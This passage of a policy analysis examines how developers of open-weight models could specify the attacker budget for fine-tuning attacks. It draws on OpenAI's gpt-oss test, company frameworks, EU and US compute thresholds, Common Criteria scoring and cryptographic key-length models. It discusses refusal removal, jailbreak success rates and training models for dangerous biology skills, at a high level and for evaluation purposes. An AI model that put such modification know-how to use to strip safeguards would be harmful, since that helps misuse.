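The high-budget end of a curve will usually be an extrapolation, since few developers will spend $10 million attacking their own model. Attackers could also learn from the curve how much money they need and which kinds of spending are worth it. OpenAI gave only high-level details of its fine-tuning method because of a similar worry. A developer could publish broad bands and show the exact figures only to regulators and outside reviewers.

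To decide whether to release the model, the developer also has to choose which attacker budget on the curve to judge it by. If the developer chooses after seeing the results, it can pick a budget at which the model looks safe. It should name one budget before testing begins, and publish the rest of the curve alongside the result at that budget.

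## What company policies, regulators and bills say about modifiers

Existing rules offer little help to a developer who wants to set an attacker budget before testing. Company policies mostly describe the attacker in words such as "realistic" or "well-resourced". Laws contain numbers, but lawmakers chose them to settle who is responsible for a modified model.

### Company frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, commits the company to estimating what the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best scaffolding available at the time. They aim for the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which includes fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Releasing the weights of an existing model can also trigger a new assessment.

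This puts the attacker near the top of the expected range but doesn't specify the attacker's compute, data or time. The seven-figure budget appeared only in the gpt-oss paper, so OpenAI could assume a different one next time without changing its policy. OpenAI is no more specific in the gpt-oss model card, where it calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

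A footnote in OpenAI's framework covers models that the company itself fine-tunes or compresses. If the original model was below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. That is sensible for a company making small changes to its own products, but an outsider may fine-tune a model precisely to get such a jump.

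OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements, as long as this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

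In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and EU law. In it, OpenAI repeats the point about lower bounds and promises safeguards that take account of how it releases a model. It also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk "may no longer hold". For an open-weight model, a cheaper fine-tuning method could be one of those conditions. This comes close to stating when the claim would expire, although OpenAI commits only to documenting the conditions.

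The Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming after Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that threshold, the company still linked to the April 2025 version.

Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, sets a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The threshold assumes a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. Anthropic says it means teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

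That sounds like OpenAI's seven-figure attacker, but the money has to pay for a whole weapons programme, including staff and laboratories, and Anthropic does not say how much would go on modifying a model. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which corresponds to RAND's $10 million tier of state attackers, though security against theft does not help once a developer has published the weights. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if its competitors don't.

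An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 from May 2025, covered testing in more detail. It required researchers to have enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" and to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques, which Anthropic defined as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. OpenAI assumes a better-equipped attacker, one with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

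Version 2.2 also included a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it, though Anthropic said such effects were very hard to estimate. The company had to reassess the model if six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the safeguard tests required for models that had crossed a threshold might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the developer released the weights. The 2026 policy relies more on published risk reports and less on tests specified in advance, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations it will need.

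Google also treats the problem mainly as one of weight theft. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigations. Explaining an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) argued for strong security because access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". The same applies to weights that Google publishes itself, such as those of its Gemma models.

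Meta's February 2025 framework described the attacker's resources in more detail than most. Meta said it would prepare the model for testing with the tools and scaffolding a particular attacker might use, and that it might consider the attacker's money and access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories. These cover much of B, but Meta attached no amounts to them. In its framework from the same month, Amazon promised to test for the outer bounds of a model's dangerous capabilities. That is demanding in principle, but the bounds that testers find depend on how much effort they make.

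### The EU's elicitation standard

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's other requirements, but not from these extra duties.

The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to match the realistic elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario. They also agree to make their safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

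Matching a realistic attacker is the right principle for an inability claim, but the Code doesn't specify that attacker's budget. One developer could assume $10,000 and another $10 million, and both could argue that they had complied. An assessor who disagreed with either would have to show that the assumed budget was unrealistic, and there is little evidence on how much attackers spend.

### One third of the original training compute

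Someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become its "provider", the party with a developer's legal duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this should happen when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. This threshold is for assigning legal duties, not for deciding how much attacker effort a safety claim must withstand. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, and the Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first.

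Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. A third of that is 700,000 hours, or $2.1 million at $3 an hour. An attacker spending at the bottom of OpenAI's seven-figure range would stay under the one-third threshold, while one spending at the top would be well over it. A third of GPT-4's reported $78 million training cost is $26 million, and for a $1 billion model it is $333 million.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured in pretraining, 558 trillion FLOP per second on each H100, the calculation is

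3.3 × 10^24 / (5.58 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 1.7 million H100 hours,

or about $5 million.

The Commission uses the one-third line to decide when a company has changed a model enough to be responsible for the result, and a share of the original compute is a reasonable basis for that decision. These sums are not forecasts of what attackers will spend, because an attacker's budget doesn't grow with the size of the model. If a developer used the one-third line as B, the assumed attacker budget would be about $16,000 for the *Deep Ignorance* model and $333 million for the $1 billion model.

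Dangerous modifications can also fall far below the one-third compute threshold. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 0.055% of pretraining compute, so it would have to be about 600 times larger to reach the threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes even less compute, and adding tools or making repeated attempts uses no training compute. An attacker who crosses the threshold formally becomes a provider, but a criminal group is unlikely to file the required documentation.

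The threshold is still useful to the original developer, because a modifier who stays below it generally doesn't take on a provider's duty to assess the changed model. If the original developer has tested only against a $10,000 attacker, a well-meaning company could spend $1 million modifying gpt-oss-120b without either of them having to check the result. Developers therefore have a reason to test well beyond cheap attacks, but this doesn't mean that anyone will spend $2.1 million on a dangerous modification.

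### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have set a similar threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model with its own developer.

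Below that line, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Its testing would also have had to address the risks of modification after training. SB 1047 therefore came closer than the EU guideline to specifying which modifications developers must address. But "reasonable care" is a legal standard, so a model would not necessarily have had to withstand every attack up to the line.

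At the *Deep Ignorance* speed, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $45 million on H100s rented at $3 an hour. The $10 million condition would have mattered only if H100s rented for less than about 67 cents an hour. The fixed compute figure would also have become a smaller share of training compute as models grew, from 30% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to 3% for one trained with 10^27.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify an attacker for them to test against. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute from the developer's later fine-tuning. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a frontier developer only by using that much compute themselves, which would cost about $150 million.

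New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further on testing by requiring developers to consider whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more compute or combining it with other software. Those are most of the options a modifier has, but the bill again set no budget for the attacker. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

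| Legal line | Compute | Approximate cost at $3 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU fallback for an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $50,000 |
| One third of gpt-oss-120b's training | 700,000 H100 hours | $2.1 million |
| EU fallback for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million |
| SB 1047's line for a fine-tuned model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $45 million |
| SB 53's line for a frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | $150 million |

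Rules based on training compute can also miss important open releases. Even if the chips that trained gpt-oss-120b ran as fast as those in the *Deep Ignorance* study, its 2.1 million chip-hours would amount to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk and California's 10^26 threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but training compute alone would probably not have brought gpt-oss-120b under the strictest rules in either place.

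### Which developers publish results

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was voluntary, and few developers have done anything similar. Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released language models in 2025. They read the documentation for each one's most popular model or model family, looking for five kinds of safeguard that matter for open weights.

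| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it, out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

The other nine were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Some are small enough that their developers may have seen little point in running an expensive attack on them. That explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, since OpenAI treated it as one of the main rivals to gpt-oss in biology.

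Casper and colleagues also checked several image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes, and found no tampering tests there either. They caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. The six mentions of data removal are weaker than they look, because some refer to examples used in later safety training and not to pretraining data. Developers have little commercial reason to do better, since a tampering test costs money and may produce an embarrassing result, while a rival who skips it can release sooner.

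The survey used download figures from 15 October 2025, so it doesn't cover later releases such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo. At least one developer, Thinking Machines, has since published something comparable, though its test of Inkling was weaker than OpenAI's and had no stated budget.

Government testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download it. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which words prompts to get around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

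For an open-weight model, that result is weak evidence of what a modifier could achieve, since modifiers can remove the refusals. A government laboratory would learn more by spending $1 million on training DeepSeek's weights for dangerous skills and measuring how capable the model becomes. It could apply the same budget to American and Chinese models, which OpenAI did not do in its comparison.

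## Rating modifiers with the Common Criteria points system

Companies that make smart cards, operating systems and firewalls also have to say how strong an attacker their products can withstand. They use a points system from the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. The developer states what the product protects and what level of attacker it should resist. An independent laboratory then tries to break the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, trace the standard back to the "Orange Book", which the US Department of Defense developed in the 1980s.

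The Common Criteria measures the effort behind an attack by its attack potential, a score that adds up points for five factors.

### Five factors and their points

The points below come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The international standards body ISO (2026) published a new edition in May.

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
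| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, working out an attack method and carrying out the attack. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Evaluators award 8 points for expertise only when separate steps of the attack need experts in different fields, such as cryptography and hardware tampering.

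Knowledge of the product means inside information. Developers share restricted information under a nondisclosure agreement, while only a few individuals know critical information. The window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs, and it counts as difficult if the attack takes at least a month of access or at least a hundred copies of the product. Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can easily download. Specialised equipment takes more effort to get, and the methodology's examples include hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

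The points system does not score an attacker's motivation. Common Criteria guidance says that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack, except at the extremes, and that the value of what the attacker wants is subjective. Bernstein objects to the "attacker economist" approach on similar grounds.

The total ranges from 0 to 57. Before testing starts, the developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The table shows which levels a product fails if an attack with a given score succeeds.

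| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential | Levels the product fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A product certified at AVA_VAN.5 should resist every attack that scores 24 or less. If the laboratory breaks it with a 21-point attack, the product fails at AVA_VAN.5 but could still pass at AVA_VAN.4. Evaluators call a weakness "residual" if exploiting it takes more effort than the chosen level covers, and the product can still be certified. The EU's version of the scheme groups the levels into two assurance grades, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 and "high" for the rest.

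To choose a level, the developer lists the attacks the product must withstand, scores each one and takes the highest score. A developer releasing a model could set B the same way before testing.

The points are less exact than they look. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose values between those in the table. Its own worked example is slightly off. An attacker at a terminal guesses another user's pass number, which has 5,026 possible values in the worst case. At 60 guesses an hour, this takes about 42 hours on average. The methodology gives the attack 1 point and calls it below Basic. By its own table, the attack should get 2 points, one for taking up to a week and one for needing easy access, and Basic starts at 0. An error of one point doesn't matter for an attack this weak, but it would change the rating of one that scored 19 or 24.

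### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smart cards have their own version of the table. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has evaluators score an attack's identification and exploitation separately, then add the two scores. Identification is the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another card, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this with step-by-step instructions from the first.

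| Requirement | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| Proficient attacker | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Standard equipment | 1 | 2 |
| Specialised equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Bespoke equipment | 5 | 6 |

The bands are also different. A card gets no rating if an attack worth 15 points or less succeeds. Basic starts at 16, Enhanced-Basic at 21, Moderate at 25 and High at 31.

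ENISA calls the assumption about shared instructions a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. Two other rules resemble what happens when someone publishes a modified model. If the first attacker extracts a master key that works on every card, exploitation earns no points, because the instructions can include the key. For a new type of attack, the development work stops counting after a date that the certification body sets.

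### Scoring two modifications

Anyone can download an open-weight model, study it in private and run it as often as they like, so knowledge and window of opportunity score zero. Knowledge might still score points if an attack needed the developer's unpublished list of filtered documents. The remaining factors, time, expertise and equipment, add up to at most 36 points.

The table scores two hypothetical modifications. In one, a proficient user removes a model's refusals in an afternoon. In the other, experts in machine learning and biology spend three months and at least $1 million training a model to be dangerous. The scores are only illustrative because no laboratory has calibrated the points for this use.

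| Factor | Afternoon's work | Three-month campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 0 | 10 |
| Expertise | 3 (proficient) | 8 (several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 3, Basic | 22, High |

If the afternoon's work makes the model dangerous, the model fails at every level. If no attack easier than the campaign makes it dangerous, it can pass at AVA_VAN.4. The campaign's failure would not be enough to pass at AVA_VAN.5, because another attack rated at 24 points or less might succeed.

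The score for the afternoon's work is fairly stable. An evaluator who considered the user an expert would give 6 points, and one who considered the GPU specialised equipment would give 7. An evaluator would have to do both to reach 10, the bottom of Enhanced-Basic. A layman could do the job with the free tool that removes refusals in a single command, and the score would then be 0.

The campaign's score is much less stable.

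| Judgement that changes | New total | Band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two months instead of three | 19 | Moderate |
| Four months instead of three | 25 | Beyond High |
| Experts in only one field | 20 | High |
| A proficient user with AI agents | 17 | Moderate |
| Rented chips count as standard | 18 | Moderate |
| The cluster of chips counts as bespoke | 25 | Beyond High |
| Two months, one field and standard chips | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
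| Four months, several fields and a bespoke cluster | 28 | Beyond High |

Reasonable evaluators could therefore put the same campaign in any of four bands. OpenAI's assumed attacker for gpt-oss is even harder to place, because OpenAI didn't say how much time the attacker had. With specialised equipment and several kinds of experts, the attack would score 16 if it took a month and 31 if it took more than six months.

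Under the smart-card rules, finding the campaign's method scores 15 points: 5 for time, 7 for expertise and 3 for equipment. If the group publishes its recipe, and a proficient user can repeat the training in under a month on similar chips, exploitation adds 12 points, and the total of 27 is rated Moderate. If the group publishes the modified weights instead, nobody has to repeat the training. The master-key rule is the closest match for this case, so exploitation adds no points and the total stays at 15, which gets no rating.

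The general table shows a similar drop. If the recipe lets a proficient user finish in two weeks, the campaign's 22 points become 9, and someone who only downloads the result scores 0. These low scores are right for the downloaders, but a developer also needs to know how hard it was to make the dangerous version the first time. For models, reporting the two smart-card scores separately would be better than adding them.

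### What the points leave out

The points system does not score money separately. At $3 an hour, $1 million pays for about 460 H100s for one month or 115 for four months. With the same experts and specialised equipment, the one-month campaign scores 16 points and the four-month campaign scores 25, although both use the same amount of computing. Three-month campaigns costing $1 million and $9 million both score 22 points if the evaluator puts their chips in the same equipment category.

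Under the methodology, the factors can substitute for each other, and evaluators should score exploitation using the less "expensive" combination. For the $1 million campaign, that would presumably be the 16-point version, if the attacker could find 460 chips at once.

Rented chips are hard to classify. ENISA sorts equipment mainly by purchase price: standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. It lists a high-end GPU card as standard. The bands apply to each piece of equipment, but it isn't clear whether that means the chip or the cluster. If a data-centre GPU costs €25,000, it is specialised, but a cluster of 150 costs €3.75 million and would be bespoke. Evaluators may reconsider a bespoke rating if attackers can rent the equipment, but the rules don't say how cheap the rental has to be.

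The points system also has no category for data. A team that downloads free training data gets the same score as a team that buys a $600,000 dataset, unless the purchase changes how long the work takes or who has to do it. The points for knowledge cover only information about the product, so they don't account for the dataset.

The points system also doesn't count spending at run time. An attacker who lets the model try a task once gets the same score as one who pays for 400 attempts, if both finish within a day. The window of opportunity can limit repeated attempts on a guarded product, but not on a downloaded model.

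The score also gives little information about H or e. In an ordinary evaluation, an attack succeeds if it violates one of the product's stated security requirements. A model that learns biology violates no such requirement, so the developer would first have to define the dangerous level of capability. The basic method leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely chance events, although evaluators can adjust the rating for them. It also doesn't account for how much damage an attack does. Malacario and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the maximum damage every time.

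### Reasons to use it anyway

The form makes evaluators write down assumptions that developers often leave out, such as how long the attacker has. Under the smart-card rules, evaluators must also justify each value, and the developer can challenge it. If they can't agree, the certification body decides.

Smart-card laboratories have had decades to compare their scores. Chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies together maintain the industry's list of attacks, and certification bodies can supply rated examples. Two laboratories that score the same card should therefore get similar results. That experience doesn't carry over to scoring a fine-tuned model, but developers and testers could build a set of rated examples in the same way.

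Some of the smart-card rules would be useful for models even without the points. Testing a new chip takes about three person-months, much less time than some attackers have. Evaluators may estimate how long a complete attack would take, but only if measurements support the estimate, and a lucky success doesn't count.

Laboratories also sometimes test special samples that have some protections switched off or contain secrets the laboratory already knows. They must then score the attack twice, once with extra points for using the special sample and once as an outsider would have to carry it out, and they normally use the lower total. Model developers have a similar advantage when they attack a filtered model with the documents they removed, as in *Deep Ignorance*. They could report the effort both with and without those documents.

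### Criticism from evaluators

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who work with the system. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) complained that laboratories have limited resources while real attackers have unlimited ones. A laboratory can do well when access to the product and inside knowledge are scarce, but it struggles to compete when everyone can get the product and learn how it works, and an open-weight model is an extreme case of this.

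Ruiz Gualda also asked whether evaluations at the lower levels should exclude any knowledge. The methodology doesn't require evaluators to know specific conference papers or detailed university theses at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and the 2022 edition keeps that exemption. For models, the exemption would excuse evaluators from reading much of the research on fine-tuning attacks, even though any attacker can find that research online.

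GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and devices, has a group of attack experts that uses the smart-card method. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), by the group's chair, lists several problems with the method. People apply it to products it was never meant for because there are few accepted alternatives. It concentrates on physical attacks and hardly considers attacks with several parts. In one attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm chip, the attacker combined four weaknesses, each worth only 6 to 8 points for identification. The same problem can arise when a company adds biology skills to a model and a hobbyist later removes its refusals. An evaluator who scores each step separately could miss the danger of the combination.

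O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic under elapsed time. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, a talk at the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference, warned that attackers use AI to compare a patched program with the vulnerable version within minutes, looking for new weaknesses. If agents also speed up model training, the same modification will earn fewer points for time.

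Malacario and colleagues, who work at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, call the methodology "too generic, abstract and subjective". They propose estimating attack potential from CVSS, a widely used score for the severity of software flaws. That would make scoring faster, but it looks less promising for AI. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores barely differed between types of attack.

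### Certificates that expire

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, normally for five years. The product may still be on sale after that, but according to Common Criteria's *Certificate Validity* (2021), the certificate moves to an archive and is no longer valid unless a reassessment has extended it.

In a reassessment, a laboratory checks whether the unchanged product still resists attackers at the level its developer originally claimed. Under the rules of IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, the certificate normally gets another five years if the product passes. If the product fails, the developer can let the agency publish the lower level it reached, and the original certificate keeps its expiry date. If the developer refuses publication, the certificate goes to the archive.

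An open-weight developer could copy this arrangement by setting T at release, repeating the attacks before that date and publishing the new result even if it was worse. Five years would be far too long. A five-year certificate expiring in December 2026 would date from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. PSA Certified, a scheme for chips and connected devices, sets no expiry date. Its *Certificate Validity* warns that confidence in a certificate diminishes with time and recommends that holders consider renewing every year. A yearly check would suit models better than a five-year certificate, but without an expiry date, each user would have to decide when the claim has lapsed.

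### Proposals for AI

Standards bodies are now adapting the points system to AI. The main project, ISO/IEC 25959, would create an attack-potential table for deep learning, the technique behind language models and modern image recognition. The proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, says the general table can't be used for deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It suggests refining the five factors with terms such as GPU time, the number of queries to the model, and whether the attacker can see the model's internals.

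Part of the motivation is the amount of research evaluators must search. BSI counts about 2,750 papers published from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. With a suitable table, evaluators could skip attacks that take more effort than their chosen level covers.

A line for GPU time would fix one of the biggest gaps for open-weight models. But the project started with image recognition, and its examples include stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. In March, when the standard was a working draft, the responsible working group's *Liaison Statement* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026) still gave image recognition as the main scope. By October the editors were also preparing attack scenarios for language models and AI agents, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). They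 may later test their points on a sample AI product.

A companion project, ISO/IEC 26160, is meant to add notes on AI to the Common Criteria and its methodology. The working group is also studying whether AI fits the standard's concept of a product, which assumes something a customer installs on its own premises. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) rates the technical ease of attacks on AI by time spent, resources, expertise, knowledge and access, which are nearly the same five factors the Common Criteria uses.

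All these projects mainly cover attacks that make an AI system malfunction or leak information. None appears to score the effort needed to retrain a downloaded model to make it more dangerous.

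## How cryptographers project attacker budgets decades ahead

A Common Criteria certificate normally lasts five years, but some encrypted data has to stay secret for much longer. Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can store it and wait for better computers. Silverman (2000), in *A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths*, points out that changing the key later cannot protect data already sent in public under the old one. Signatures are easier, because people can sign a document again with a longer key before the old one becomes too weak. Silverman estimates that a short web session may need protection for a day, the signature on a contract for 30 years, and the identity of a spy for a century.

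A developer can't add protection to weights after publishing them either, so releasing a model, like choosing a key for long-lived data, requires estimating what attackers will be able to do years later.

### Lenstra and Verheul's model

On the key-length calculation website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, Giry and Bulens (2020) credit Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul with the first mathematical method based on concrete parameters for choosing key lengths. Lenstra and Verheul described it in 1999 and published the full version in 2001 as *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*.

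The simplest case is a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. If an attacker can do no better than try every key, finding a key of b bits takes about 2^(b − 1) attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. The model also covers RSA, a system whose public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can break the key.

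| Parameter | Default value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long protection must last | The user chooses a year | The data |
| Security margin | As hard to break as DES was in 1982 | Commercial use of DES |
| Growth in computing | Doubles every 18 months for the same money | Moore's law |
| Growth in attackers' budgets | Doubles every ten years | Growth of the US economy, including inflation |
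| Progress in codebreaking | None for symmetric ciphers; work halves every 18 months for RSA | The previous 25 years or so |

The US government introduced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher with 56-bit keys, in 1977, with a review due every five years. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assume that businesses could reasonably trust it until 1982. Breaking one key would have taken about 1,100 years on an ordinary PC of the late 1990s. But a 1980 estimate put the price of a machine that could do it in two days at $50 million, and they accept that some organisations could have paid that. The 1982 default therefore gives commercial users a security margin but no assurance against a rich government. Users who trusted DES for longer, or never trusted it, can enter a different year.

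They tested the assumption that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months against machines for breaking DES. Scaled down to $1 million, the 1980 machine would have needed 100 days. At the assumed rate, a machine at the same price would be about 400 times faster by 1993 and need roughly six hours. That year, the cryptographer Mike Wiener published a $1 million design that would take 3.5 hours. The prediction was less accurate for 1998, when a machine actually built for $130,000 took about 24 times as long as predicted, apparently because small machines give poor value for money.

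### The formula, worked for 2026

For a symmetric cipher about as fast as DES, the number of bits needed for protection until year y is

56 + (12/18 + 1/10) × (y − 1982).

Computing power doubles 12/18 times a year, and budgets double 1/10 times a year. By 2026, 44 years after 1982, cheaper computing adds 29.3 bits and bigger budgets add 4.4. Added to the 1982 baseline of 56 bits, these give 89.7, and the paper's table lists 90.

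An attacker in 2026 has 21 times as much money as in 1982 and gets about 680 million times as much computing per dollar. The paper also gives the attacker's budget in dollars. A machine that could break a key of the recommended length in a day would have cost at least $40 million in 1982 and would cost at least $840 million in 2026.

Lenstra's 2004 handbook chapter *Key Lengths* simplified the model by leaving out budget growth. He measured attacks in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the days it runs, and set adequate protection at about 40 million dollar-days in any year. A $40 million machine running for one day and a $1 million machine running for 40 days therefore count as equal effort.

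The table shows how much the 2026 answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Bits needed in 2026 | Work for the attacker, compared with the default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 90 | 1 |
| Budgets don't grow | 86 | 1/21 |
| DES trusted until 1990 | 84 | 1/70 |
| Computing doubles every 24 months | 83 | 1/160 |
| Computing doubles every 12 months | 105 | 26,000 |

These estimates of the attacker differ enormously, but that hardly matters to a designer, because a 128-bit key is longer than any of them requires, and Lenstra notes that longer symmetric keys barely slow a system down. By the default formula, 128 bits would be enough until 2075, though he thinks it far-fetched to use such a model beyond about 2050.

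RSA needs much longer keys because factoring is far faster than trying every possibility. The best published method, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where n is the number to factor. Lenstra and Verheul also expected the methods to improve. From 1999 to 2026, halving the work every 18 months would make factoring about 260,000 times easier, on top of the growth in computing and budgets. Their table recommends 2,236 bits for 2026, or 1,792 if one takes account of the price of the hardware.

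The model also covers attackers who can do only part of the work. An attacker who does a tenth of it has a 10% chance of finding a symmetric key but only about a 1% chance of finding an elliptic-curve key, because the chance for elliptic curves grows with the square of the effort. With the number field sieve, a tenth of the work achieves nothing. Cryptographers can therefore calculate how e, the chance of failure, changes with B. Developers have no such rule for fine-tuning, where an attacker with a tenth of the budget might get nothing or almost everything.

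### Attacks that nobody has published

Lenstra and Verheul use published attacks only to work out how much computing an attack takes, and they assume that unpublished work is many years ahead. They therefore don't treat the first public factoring of a 512-bit RSA key, in 1999, as evidence that 1,024-bit keys would be safe for many years. To illustrate the gap between published and unpublished work, they recount that when Wiener presented his $1 million machine at a conference, somebody offered him, for 15% less, a similar machine that was already five years old.

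AI companies may now be in the position that intelligence agencies held then. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had unpublished results relevant to codebreaking, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that he rejected the rumour that one of them had a practical way to factor large numbers.

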